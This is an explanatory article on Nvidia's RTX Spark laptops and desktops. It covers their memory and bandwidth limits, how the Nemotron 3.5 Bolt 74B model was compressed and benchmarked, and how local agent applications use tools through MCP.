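# Nvidia's RTX Spark launch software: local AI agents, creative tools and game characters

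## The announcement of 13 October 2026 and the computers it was for

RTX Spark is Nvidia's chip for Windows PCs. It combines a general-purpose Arm processor, the type used in nearly all phones, with an Nvidia graphics processor, and the two share one pool of memory. The name also covers the laptops and small desktops that contain the chip. Nvidia has sold graphics processors for Windows machines since the 1990s, but the main processors in those machines usually came from Intel or AMD. In *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, Timm describes RTX Spark as the first Nvidia chip that can run Windows laptops and mini PCs without an Intel or AMD processor.

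On 13 October 2026, Nvidia announced software for RTX Spark laptops, three days before the first of them went on sale. A member of the Windows 11 Forum reposted the announcement as *NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16*. It has four parts: AI agents that run on the laptop itself, faster versions of creative programs such as Adobe's Photoshop, tools for software developers, and games, including a small language model for game characters. Much of the software relies on local AI models, which run on the user's own computer, whereas most people use AI over the internet, on a company's servers.

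Nvidia unveiled the chip on 1 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts RTX Spark processor for Windows laptops, compact desktops* (2026), and gave its configurations on 3 September at IFA, the Berlin electronics fair. In the week before the software announcement, Nvidia and Microsoft set the sale date at a Windows event, and preorders opened on 7 October. Nvidia announced the software on 13 October, and the laptops went on sale on 16 October. The first compact desktops went on sale on 18 November, according to Walker's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (2026). Nvidia had promised them for October in its IFA post, *Sparks Fly* (2026), so they were a few weeks late.

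### Parameters, tokens and memory

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets their values, which determine what the model produces for any input. Model names usually include the parameter count, so a 120B model has 120 billion parameters. The model handles text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. To write an answer, it computes one token, adds it to the text so far, and computes the next from the longer text, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times.

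Size is the main obstacle to doing this at home. Developers commonly publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, and at that precision a 120B model fills 240 GB. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit scheme, a small group of parameters shares one scaling factor, and software rounds each parameter to the nearest of at most sixteen values, the limit for 4 bits. The 120B model then takes 60 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, by an amount that depends on the model and the method. RTX Spark's Blackwell-generation graphics processor can compute directly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review*, NVFP4 performs better and uses less memory than 8-bit formats.

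Memory also has to hold data for the text in progress. The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including the user's instructions, any documents, and what the model has already written. The software stores intermediate results for each of those tokens to avoid recomputing them at every step. This store grows with the text, so a long document leaves less memory for the parameters. Walker lists 120B models among those that the RTX Spark desktops can run. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model would leave a little over half of a 128 GB machine's memory for the text, Windows and other programs.

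Mixture-of-experts models reduce the computation per token but not the memory required. They contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion for each token (its active parameters), it does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 10B model. All 70 billion still have to be in memory, because the next token may use different experts.

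An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps by using other software. The program gives the model the task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request, such as to open a file or search a folder. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's context window and runs the model again, repeating this until the output marks the task as finished. Because the results accumulate in the context window, an agent uses tokens much faster than a person chatting does. Cloud services usually charge for those tokens. Walker argues for running agents locally because it avoids the per-token charges and keeps the files they process on the PC.

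### The chip

Nvidia makes two versions of the chip, which it also calls the N1X. Its specification table lists both for laptops but only the larger one for desktops.

| Machine | Arm processor | Graphics processor | Unified memory | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, full version | 20 cores | 6,144 CUDA cores | up to 128 GB | 45 to 80 W |
| Laptop, smaller version | 18 cores | 5,120 CUDA cores | up to 64 GB | 45 to 80 W |
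| Compact desktop | 20 cores | 6,144 CUDA cores | up to 128 GB | 140 W |

CUDA cores are the graphics processor's general arithmetic units. The processor also has Tensor Cores, which suit a narrower set of jobs, such as running language models, according to SiliconANGLE. The Arm processor carries Nvidia's Grace name, but the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek also worked on it, according to Gibson (2026) in *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops*.

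Nvidia's table now allows up to 64 GB of memory in the smaller version. In September, Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops* both gave it 24 or 32 GB. A local 120B model at 4 bits would not fit in 32 GB, and in 64 GB it would leave almost no memory for Windows.

Nvidia calls the shared pool unified memory. A separate graphics card has its own memory, and if a model is too big for it, part of the model has to go in the PC's main memory, which the card can reach only over a much slower connection. On RTX Spark, the graphics processor can use nearly the whole pool, but the operating system and every open program also use it, so a model can never use the full 128 GB advertised.

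Nvidia's headline figure for the chip is "up to 1 petaflop of FP4 AI performance". A petaflop is a million billion (10^15) additions or multiplications per second, and FP4 means that the input numbers are 4 bits long. The figure is a theoretical peak for the Tensor Cores. The chip is much slower at the 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that many other programs use.

Nvidia's FP4 ratings for Blackwell chips also tend to assume sparsity, meaning that half the parameters in each small group are zero and the hardware skips them. Few of the models that people download have that pattern. Nvidia does not mention sparsity in its table for RTX Spark, but the number of cores suggests that the rating includes it, in which case an ordinary model can use at most about half a petaflop. Nvidia gives the same "up to 1 PFLOP" rating for the DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop for AI developers. Notebookcheck considers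 the two chips practically identical on paper and, based on benchmarks, advises caution about Nvidia's marketing.

The words "up to" also cover differences in power draw. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) gives one petaflop for the laptops, and Walker gives the same figure for the desktops, though the desktop chip may draw 140 watts and the laptop chip at most 80. A thin laptop that limits its chip to 45 watts is unlikely to sustain the clock speed needed to reach that peak.

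For a chatbot or an agent, the petaflop is in any case seldom what limits the speed. To compute each token, the chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory, and memory delivers only so many bytes per second. Nvidia's table omits this bandwidth. Technical City's *NVIDIA N1X 40SM*, an entry in a hardware database, puts it at 273.2 GB/s. That agrees with the DGX Spark, whose memory passes 256 bits, or 32 bytes, about 8.5 billion times a second. Dividing the bandwidth by the bytes the chip must fetch gives a ceiling on writing speed:

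tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the computer must read 35 GB from memory for each token an ordinary 70B model generates, which limits it to about 8 tokens per second. The mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion active parameters needs only 5 GB per token, so its limit is about 55. These limits assume that the model generates one token at a time, and real speeds with that method are lower. Software can partly get around the limits by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass.

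Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the 70B model needs about 140 billion operations per token. Half a petaflop would be enough for more than 3,000 tokens per second, so the Tensor Cores are idle most of the time while the model generates text, waiting for data from memory. They matter more when the model processes a long prompt, because the chip can handle many tokens in each pass through the parameters. Image generation also depends more on arithmetic than on memory.

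A conventional graphics card has less memory but more bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* compares the DGX Spark's 273 GB/s with the 672 GB/s of the GeForce RTX 5070, which has the same number of CUDA cores but only 12 GB of memory. The card should generate text more than twice as fast with a model that fits in 12 GB, but the 35 GB model does not fit. RTX Spark is best suited to models that need a lot of memory but read little of it for each token, as large mixture-of-experts models generally do.

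Android Authority also gives a higher figure, 600 GB/s, for NVLink-C2C, the connection between the Arm processor and the graphics processor. That figure counts traffic in both directions, and the link's speed does not increase the speed of the memory.

### The machines and their prices

Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI make the laptops. Preorders started at $2,599, according to *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026). *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026) lists models from Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra at that price to Dell's XPS 16 at $3,799. In September, Windows Central had expected the smaller version of the chip to bring some laptops closer to $2,000, but none of those models came near that.

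Each laptop's maker also decides how much memory to install, from 24 GB upwards. One RTX Spark laptop can therefore hold a model five times as large as another can, and a buyer who wants one for local AI should probably check the memory first.

The first compact desktops came from Asus, Dell and MSI. Walker lists Acer, Gigabyte and HP models as due to follow, along with Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a machine for developers. Nvidia intends the desktops to stay on and keep agents and scheduled jobs running while a laptop is being carried around or used for other work. They also have a 10-gigabit network port, which helps with moving model files of tens of gigabytes.

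All of these machines run Windows 11 on an Arm processor, but developers compiled most existing Windows programs for Intel and AMD processors. Windows can translate these programs as they run, which slows them somewhat. Native versions, compiled for Arm, need no translation, and much of the software work around the launch consisted of producing them. Linux support came later and was only partial. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source*, announced experimental support for two versions, Ubuntu and Omarchy, on the laptops on 1 December.

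### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia described the updates it listed on 13 October as "new and upcoming", a phrase that covers both finished products and plans. The table lists the availability Nvidia stated that day for each item. The entry is "no date" where Nvidia used the present tense and gave no date, as with "moves out of beta".

| Item | What Nvidia announced | Availability stated on 13 October |
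|---|---|---|
| Agent applications (GitHub Copilot, Hermes, OpenClaw, Perplexity, Pi, WorkBuddy) | Easier set-up, limits on what agents may do through Nvidia's OpenShell and Microsoft's MXC, and a choice between local and cloud models | No date |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B | A language model for agents | 15 October |
| PAIR | The end of the beta test for software that shares one PC's AI models with other computers in the home, and support for llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models | No date |
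| Adobe Photoshop and Premiere | Up to twice the performance, after a redesign around the graphics processor | "Coming soon" |
| Broadcast 2.3 | Video upscaling, extra video frames, processing of recorded files, and control by agents, in Nvidia's app for microphone and camera effects | No date |
| ComfyUI | Extra frames and high dynamic range for AI-generated video, in a program for making images and video | Available now |
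| Blender 5.3 | Cleaner previews of ray-traced scenes in the free 3D program, through Nvidia's DLSS Ray Reconstruction | November |
| PyTorch, Python, CUDA and the CUDA libraries | Versions of the standard tools for AI programming that work on RTX Spark | Available now |
| Coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Pi and others) | Optimization for RTX Spark | Available now |
| llama.cpp | A Windows app, and support for what Nvidia calls "decision models" | No date |
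| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | A small language model for game characters | 23 October |
| Games | Support for hundreds of games and their anti-cheat software; a faster DLSS 5 model; a new mode for DLSS Frame Generation; an update to RTX Remix, a tool for reworking older games | Game support at launch; DLSS 5 model on 16 October; Frame Generation mode available now in beta; RTX Remix on 23 October |

Two of the rows list models with nearly the same name, the Bolt 74B and the Bolt E4B. Both belong to Nemotron, Nvidia's family of language models. The 74B is for agents, and the much smaller E4B is for conversation and game characters.

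Nvidia was most definite about its own products and the developer tools. It gave no date for the Adobe speed-up, which would matter to more buyers than most of the other items. Gibson reports that native beta versions of Photoshop and Premiere were available when the laptops went on sale, with the 3D program Substance to follow. A native version only removes the need for translation, but the doubling in speed that Nvidia advertised depends on the redesign.

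The table also leaves out a condition about memory. Gibson describes the Bolt 74B as a model for "supported RTX Spark configurations", not for every RTX Spark machine, and a laptop with 24 GB has to fit both Windows and the model into that memory.

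## Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B, a model for agents that fits in 24 GB

Nvidia released Bolt 74B on 15 October, the date it had announced two days earlier. The full name, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB, refers to the model's 74 billion parameters, the 9 billion of them active for each token, and the 24 GB of memory it fits in. The model accepts text, images and video, can call tools, and has a context window of 128K (131,072) tokens, enough for a full-length novel.

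At 16 bits per parameter, 74 billion parameters take 148 GB, more memory than any RTX Spark machine has. Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), describes how the company reduced this to about 22 GB. Its engineers removed more than a third of a larger finished model, retrained the rest, and stored most of the remaining parameters in about 2 bits each.

### From 120 billion parameters to 74 billion

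The larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Nvidia released it on the same day, after training it on about 26 trillion tokens, according to *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026). Part of that training was distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher model. For each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This gives the student more information than the text alone, which contains only the token that came next. Super VL's teacher was the still larger Nemotron 3 Ultra (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026), and Super VL was the teacher for Bolt 74B.

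Super VL has 88 layers: 40 expert layers with 512 experts each, 40 Mamba-2 layers and eight attention layers. The experts hold nearly all the parameters, so Nvidia cut only the experts. It ran 8 million tokens through the model to rank the experts in each layer, and the channels inside the experts, by importance. A small auxiliary network then set how many experts and channels to keep in each layer. Some layers kept 496 experts and others as few as 240, and the experts' internal width fell from 2,688 to between 1,536 and 2,560.

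Nvidia calls this method Star Elastic. Training works by small adjustments, but a layer has to keep either 304 experts or 368, with nothing in between. During the search, the software therefore runs all the options at once as a weighted average and gradually shifts the weights towards the options that serve best. Distillation favours larger layers, because they stay closer to the parent's predictions, and a penalty on size works against it. If P is the estimated parameter count of the current mixture and b is the target, the penalty depends on the relative error δ:

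δ = |P ÷ b − 1|, and the penalty is 0 if δ ≤ 0.05, otherwise δ

The choice settled within the first 8 billion tokens of training. Nvidia then fixed the layout and continued distillation up to 120 billion tokens, using a 128K context for the last 48 billion. The run took about 64 hours on 128 graphics processors. In July, Nvidia had used another method, Puzzle, to shrink the previous Super model to almost the same size. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes how Puzzle gives each alternative version of a layer a quality score, then solves an optimization problem to find the best combination. With Star Elastic, the parameters adapt to the cuts during the search.

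Nvidia also reduced the number of experts that process each token from 22 to 9. Active parameters fell only from 12 billion to 9 billion, because most of them are outside the experts that the routing network selects.

Before any further training, the smaller model averaged 54.7 on nine benchmarks, against 57.6 for Super VL. Nvidia then reattached the parent's image encoder, which it had left uncut, and trained the model on worked examples and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Some of the tasks ran on a simulated server for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common format that agents use to operate other applications. Training on these tasks raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of such tool use, from about 48 to 56.

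### Why a long context takes little memory

In an attention layer, the model compares each new token with every earlier token in the context. It stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, and this KV cache grows with the text. A Mamba-2 layer uses the same amount of memory after 100,000 tokens as after ten, because it stores only a fixed-size block of numbers, called its state, and updates it with each token. A fixed-size state cannot preserve every detail of a long text, so designers of such hybrids usually keep a few attention layers for exact recall. Expert layers process each token separately and store nothing about earlier ones.

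Bartlett (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, worked out the size of the cache from the model file. Each of the eight attention layers stores keys and values for two "heads" of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

8 layers × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes per token

For 131,072 tokens, that comes to exactly 1,024 MiB (1.07 GB), and llama.cpp reported the same figure when Bartlett ran the model. The Mamba-2 state took 165 MiB at every context length.

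Replacing only the forty Mamba-2 layers with similar attention layers would make the cache six times as large, about 6 GiB, and the model would no longer fit on a 24 GB graphics card with a full context. Bartlett calculates that the cache would be 11 times as large if all 88 layers were attention layers, but that comparison is too generous to Nvidia because expert layers would store nothing in a conventional model either.

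### Two bits per parameter

Nvidia uses IQ2_XXS, a llama.cpp format that encodes parameters in groups of eight rather than rounding each one to one of the four values that 2 bits allow. For each group, 8 bits select the best-fitting pattern from a fixed table of 256, where each pattern is a set of eight magnitudes. Another 7 bits give seven of the signs, which determine the eighth. Four groups share a 4-bit scaling factor, so 32 parameters take 64 bits, or 2 bits each. A further 16-bit scaling factor for every 256 parameters brings the average to 2.0625 bits.

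This is much coarser than the 4-bit formats that people normally use on their own computers, and Nvidia calls it "lossy by design". The company argues that a large model at 2 bits makes better use of a given amount of memory than a smaller one at higher precision. It applied the format only to the experts and left the other layers at 4.5 bits or more.

To limit the damage, Nvidia trained the model with the rounding in place. In this kind of training, the software computes the output from the rounded parameters but makes its corrections to a more precise copy, so the parameters move towards values at which rounding does less harm. The teacher was the 16-bit version of Bolt 74B itself. Nvidia tried several ways of measuring the difference between the two models' predictions and got the best results with the Jaccard distance, where p_s and p_t are the probabilities that the student and the teacher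 give to each possible next token:

loss = 1 − (sum of the smaller of p_s and p_t) ÷ (sum of the larger of p_s and p_t)

Suppose the teacher gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the student gives each 0.5. The smaller probabilities for each word add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the loss is one minus 0.8/1.2, or one third. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities match. Nvidia trained the student this way on 26 billion tokens, then on another 10 million with an improved version of the teacher. The choice of training text mattered more than it had in the company's 4-bit work.

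### The memory sum

If all 74 billion parameters took 2.0625 bits, the file would be 19.1 GB. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* lists the size and precision of each component, which together give the number of parameters.

| Component | Parameters | Bits each | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.9 billion | 2.0625 | 17.50 GB |
| Mamba-2 layers | 4.4 billion | 4.5 | 2.47 GB |
| Token embedding and output layer | 1.1 billion | 8.5 | 1.14 GB |
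| Attention layers, and the projections into and out of the experts | 0.6 billion | 8.5 | 0.66 GB |
| Routing networks and small filters | 0.06 billion | 32 | 0.24 GB |
| All weights | 74 billion | | 22.01 GB |

The half bits come from scaling factors. The token embedding is the table that turns each token into numbers, and the output layer turns the final numbers into a probability for each token. Only about 6 billion parameters are outside the experts, but storing them at higher precision adds 2.9 GB to the simple estimate.

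Bartlett gives the file size as 22.02 GB, in line with this table. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, lists Nvidia's file at 23.6 GB in its guide, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*. Unsloth says the official file stores its token embedding at 32 bits, which would increase the embedding from 0.57 to 2.15 GB and the total to 23.59 GB, so there may be two versions of the file. A mix-up of units would produce almost the same difference, because 22.02 GiB (counted in units of 2^30 bytes) equals 23.64 GB, but this explanation fits less well because the table's total is already in GB. The 32-bit embedding doesn't explain why Unsloth lists its own version at 23.1 GB, since that version differs only in having an 8-bit embedding and should therefore be 22 GB.

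### 24 GB or 32 GB

Nvidia's 24 GB budget also has to cover the memory the model needs while running. The cache for a 128K context takes 0.54 GB at 8 bits per number, the Mamba-2 state and working space take 0.33 GB, and a draft model that speeds up the output takes 0.96 GB. With the model's weights, the total is 23.83 GB. The budget leaves out the image encoder, which would add 1.68 GB, so the model fits in 24 GB only for text.

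The budget also leaves out Windows, which shares the same memory on RTX Spark. A laptop sold with 24 GB has 25.8 billion bytes, so the model would leave 2 GB for everything else, and Microsoft's minimum for Windows 11 is 4 GB. Giving up the draft model and the long context would free only another 1.5 GB, so the model would still be too big for a 24 GB RTX Spark laptop.

Unsloth recommends about 32 GB of ordinary or unified memory for short contexts, and 48 to 64 GB for more room. For 24 GB, it offers a 20.7 GB download with some of the experts cut to 1 bit. Nvidia's instructions on the model card start at graphics cards with 32 GB, and Bartlett points out that they contain no settings for a 24 GB card. On RTX Spark, 32 GB would leave about 10 GB for Windows and other programs, which is probably the practical minimum.

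Bartlett tested the 24 GB claim on an RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020 with that much memory. With a 128K context and a 16-bit cache, but without the draft model or image encoder, the model's memory use peaked at 22,266 of the card's 24,576 MiB. Either component would fit in the remaining 2,310 MiB, but the two together would need about 2,500.

### Speed

At 2.0625 bits each, 9 billion active parameters would take up 2.3 GB. Reading them for every token at RTX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s would limit output to 118 tokens per second.

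This is about twice the true figure, because most of the active parameters are outside the 2-bit experts. For every token, the chip reads all the Mamba-2 and attention layers, the output layer, the routing networks and the shared experts, which process every token. Together these take 4.4 GB. The nine selected experts in each of the forty layers add only 0.3 to 0.5 GB. The total of about 4.8 GB per token limits the speed to roughly 57 tokens per second. Storing the experts in 2 bits makes the model fit in 24 GB but contributes much less to its speed, since the Mamba-2 layers alone account for half of the data read.

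Nvidia measured 84 tokens per second on RTX Spark, well above this ceiling. The difference comes from the draft model, which has 1.1 billion parameters and guesses the next seven tokens in one pass. Bolt 74B then checks all seven in a single pass, accepts them up to the first one that fails, and adds one token itself. In standard versions of this technique, the check ensures that the main model still chooses the words and the guesses affect only the speed.

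A draft model that predicts seven tokens at once can easily produce a bad combination. If a sentence could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", separate predictions for each position might give "New Angeles". Nvidia's method, LiLiCorr, keeps eight candidates for each position, scores how well neighbouring candidates fit together, and then selects a sequence from left to right. On recorded agent tasks, Nvidia estimates that each pass yields 4.2 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 for DSpark, an earlier method.

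The gain depends on the kind of text. In Nvidia's tests, a pass produced more than five tokens for code but only about three and a half for creative writing. Nvidia measured its 84 tokens per second on coding prompts, the most favourable category, so prose would probably run at around 55.

Checking several tokens at once also adds more memory reads in a mixture-of-experts model than in an ordinary one, because each token may need different experts. If eight tokens shared no experts, the chip would read about 8 GB for the main model and another 1 GB or more for the draft model. It could still make about 30 passes per second, or generate 150 tokens per second at five tokens per pass. Nvidia's result is a little over half of that.

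The tests ran on a Surface Laptop Ultra with 128 GB of memory, using llama.cpp on Windows 11. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* gives results for three rival models on the same laptop, each at about 4 bits and with its own drafting method. The second test measures how long each model took to replay a set of recorded agent sessions.

| Model | Tokens per second, coding | Replay of agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
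| Bolt 74B | 84 | 601 seconds |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 97 | 454 seconds |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (Google) | 101 | 481 seconds |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 28 | 1,043 seconds |

Bolt 74B writes almost as fast as the two small mixture-of-experts models, but it took a third longer than Qwen3.6 over the agent sessions, which are closer to what Nvidia built it for. The 84 tokens per second appears to be the only speed published so far for Bolt 74B on RTX Spark, and it comes from Nvidia, which sells the chip.

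Bartlett's RTX 3090 generated about 90 tokens per second without a draft model. Its memory bandwidth of 936 GB/s sets a ceiling of about 195 tokens per second, so it reached a little under half. If RTX Spark reached the same fraction of its own ceiling, it would generate only about 26 tokens per second without a draft model.

The speed held up well in long contexts. Bartlett measured 91 tokens per second with 4,096 tokens in the cache and 82 with 102,400. Reducing the cache to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, cut the long-context speed to 61. Each long-context figure comes from a single run. Long inputs also take time to read. The card processed a short prompt at 1,605 tokens per second, and at that rate 100,000 tokens would take more than a minute.

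An RTX 3090 is also cheaper than an RTX Spark laptop, though it needs a desktop PC. Its median price in 226 eBay sales was $1,580, according to Bartlett's newsletter, *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090* (2026), while the laptops start at $2,599.

### Benchmark results

Nvidia compared Bolt 74B with its parent and with open models of similar memory size. Higher scores are always better. All scores are percentages except those for GDPVal-AA, which are an index.

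| Benchmark | Super VL | Bolt 74B, 16-bit | Bolt 74B, 2-bit | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 37.2 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 48.7 | 26.3 |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (professional work) | 34.5 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| WebArena (operating websites) | 57.4 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 36.6 | 38.2 |
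| MCP-Atlas (using tools through MCP) | 51.2 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 51.2 | no score |
| Tau3 Banking (customer service) | 19.9 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| PinchBench (assistant tasks) | 90.3 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 74.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 79.6 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 22.2 |

On Terminal-Bench, Bolt 74B lost 8 points when Nvidia removed parameters and 3 more from 2-bit storage. Factual recall fell about equally in both steps and ended below that of the two smaller rivals. Weaker recall matters less for an agent that can look things up, and Bolt 74B's largest lead was on BrowseComp, where it could use a web search service. That result depends on an internet connection, even though the model runs locally.

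Nvidia's comparison puts Bolt 74B at a disadvantage in one respect. Nvidia scored Qwen3.6 at 16 bits, which takes about 70 GB, and a 4-bit version that fits in 24 GB might do slightly worse. Other choices favour Bolt 74B. Its fine-tuning data included sets made to target particular benchmarks, among them Terminal-Bench, GPQA Diamond, WebArena and MCP-Atlas. The model had not necessarily seen the test questions, but its lead on those tests may be larger than its lead on a user's own work. Nvidia also ran WebArena with its own test software and scoring. For MCP-Atlas, it lists 51.2 for Qwen3.6 because it could not reproduce the published 62.8, which would put Qwen3.6 well ahead. The table of scores omits the newer Qwen3.8 27B.

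Bartlett ran one independent quality test, in which models classified 47 requests for Bartlett's own agent. Bolt 74B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, tied with the control model. A test this small and simple could easily miss a real difference.

### Local and frontier models

According to Dotson's summary, Nvidia presents Bolt 74B as good enough for users to hand it everyday projects, "including writing and debugging code", without using the cloud. The technical report calls 84 tokens per second "more than sufficient for long-horizon agentic applications". That speed may be sufficient, but whether an agent completes a long task depends mostly on the quality of the model.

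Nvidia does not compare Bolt 74B with any frontier model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the kind that people would otherwise use through the cloud. Bolt 74B's parent model, Super VL, beats it by 11 points on Terminal-Bench. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that Super VL solves only 24.6% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. Running several attempts in parallel and letting the model check its own results raised this to 34.5%, but took far more computation, which is scarcer on a laptop than in a data centre. The leading cloud models are well ahead of Super VL on work of this kind, so they must be even further ahead of Bolt 74B.

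Bolt 74B's own scores also vary too much between tasks for a general verdict. It gets 88% on PinchBench, nearly as much as its parent, and a local agent now seems a reasonable choice for short jobs such as sorting files or drafting a reply. But it fails about half of the tasks on Terminal-Bench and WebArena, and five out of six in the banking test. It can still be useful as a coding assistant if the user checks each result, but Nvidia's claim is premature for long tasks, where leaving the model unsupervised would be risky.

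### What is open

Anyone can download Bolt 74B's weights, in 16-bit and 2-bit versions, along with the draft model. Unsloth's download page, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, gives the license as OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive Linux Foundation license that allows commercial use and modification. The page also names two of Nvidia's published dataset collections, one for pretraining and one for later training.

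Nvidia says it is releasing datasets and training recipes along with the weights for Super VL. The Bolt 74B technical report lists only model weights among its releases, though it describes the compression and training in detail, including many of the settings. Another laboratory could follow the method with Nvidia's published tools but might not be able to reproduce the exact model. Few would need to, since developers can already use the 16-bit weights to train the model further or compress it differently.

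## Agent applications and the limits on what they may do

Bolt 74B only produces text, so it needs an agent application, which developers call a harness, to work with a user's files and programs. The same harness can run different models, and its settings largely determine how much harm a wrong output can do.

Nvidia named six such applications on 13 October.

| Application | Maker | Main use |
|---|---|---|
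| Hermes | Nous Research | General-purpose agent |
| OpenClaw | Open-source project that Peter Steinberger started | Personal assistant for email, calendar and files |
| Portable Computer | Perplexity, the AI search company | Research, data analysis and office tasks |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub, which Microsoft owns | Programming |
| Pi | Open-source project that Mario Zechner started | Programming |
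| WorkBuddy | Tencent | Office work |

Hermes stores information between sessions and writes "skills", reusable instructions for jobs it has done before. It can also split a job among several subagents, each making its own model calls. OpenClaw runs continuously. *Run OpenClaw For Free On NVIDIA RTX GPUs & DGX Spark* (Gore, 2026) describes it as a secretary that manages the calendar, sends reminders and drafts replies using the user's files and earlier emails. In September, Nvidia called it the largest AI project on GitHub, with more than 380,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. Nvidia's examples for Portable Computer include searching two years of brokerage statements and tax returns for avoidable fees, and posting data analysis results to a team's Slack channel.

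### Installation

A local agent needs a harness, a model and a server, which loads the model and answers the harness's requests. Until this autumn, users mostly had to assemble these themselves. In May, Nvidia's *Hermes Unlocks Self-Improving AI Agents* told readers to download Hermes from GitHub and pair it with a model and a server of their choice, such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama. Users also had to pick a quantization that fitted their memory and keep all the parts up to date.

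Hermes now does most of this on Windows after one click. It detects the Nvidia graphics processor, chooses a suitable model and settings, and runs the model in its own copy of llama.cpp. The OpenClaw Windows app has a similar set-up for graphics processors with at least 24 GB of memory. Perplexity took the same approach from the beginning with Portable Computer, which HotHardware describes as a single bundle that downloads the model, server and harness together. It came out in August for Linux machines such as the DGX Spark, and a Windows version followed.

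Nvidia had announced all three of these changes in early September, and the Hermes one was already available then, so the "streamlined" set-up in the October announcement was only partly new. It was also never exclusive to RTX Spark, since the same installers work on PCs with Nvidia graphics cards. RTX Spark does prompt owners to choose an agent as soon as they start the machine, according to a picture caption in Multiplayer.it's *Dai super NPC di Skyrim ai nuovi tool Adobe* (2026).

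### One request, step by step

Many agents operate other software through MCP, which Anthropic published as an open standard in 2024. An application that supports it comes with an MCP server, a small program that offers a list of tools and translates each call into the application's own commands. (It has nothing to do with the server that runs the model.)

Suppose a user wants a round table with four legs in the 3D program Blender and has an MCP server for it.

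1. The agent application asks the MCP server what tools it has. The server returns a name for each tool, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
2. The application puts these descriptions in the model's context window, along with the user's request.
3. The model outputs a tool call instead of an answer. For the table top, the call might contain the following:

   `{"name": "add_object", "arguments": {"shape": "cylinder", "radius": 0.6, "height": 0.04}}`

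4. The application checks the call against the user's settings, shows a confirmation box if they require one, and sends the call to the MCP server.
5. The server runs the matching Blender command and returns a result, such as the new object's name or an error message.
6. The application adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. The next call might add a leg.

The loop ends when the model outputs ordinary text with no tool call in it.

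The model interacts with Blender only through the server. If the server returns only the word "done", nothing in the model's context will show that the legs are floating above the floor. Some servers return a picture of the scene, which helps if the model accepts images. Tool descriptions also take up space, so connecting a dozen applications can fill much of a small context window before the user types anything.

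MCP can also connect agents to hardware. In June, Nvidia connected its assistant, G-Assist, to Elgato's Stream Deck, a panel of programmable buttons, through an MCP server from Elgato. Many older programs have no MCP server. For those, Nvidia has worked with H Company, whose agent software takes in an image of the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. This works with nearly any program, but the agent can take a wrong step if it misreads a button, and processing an image at every step takes time. Nvidia said in June that it had doubled the speed of H Company's software on Nvidia graphics processors and cut its memory use by 35%.

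### A beginner tries Blender

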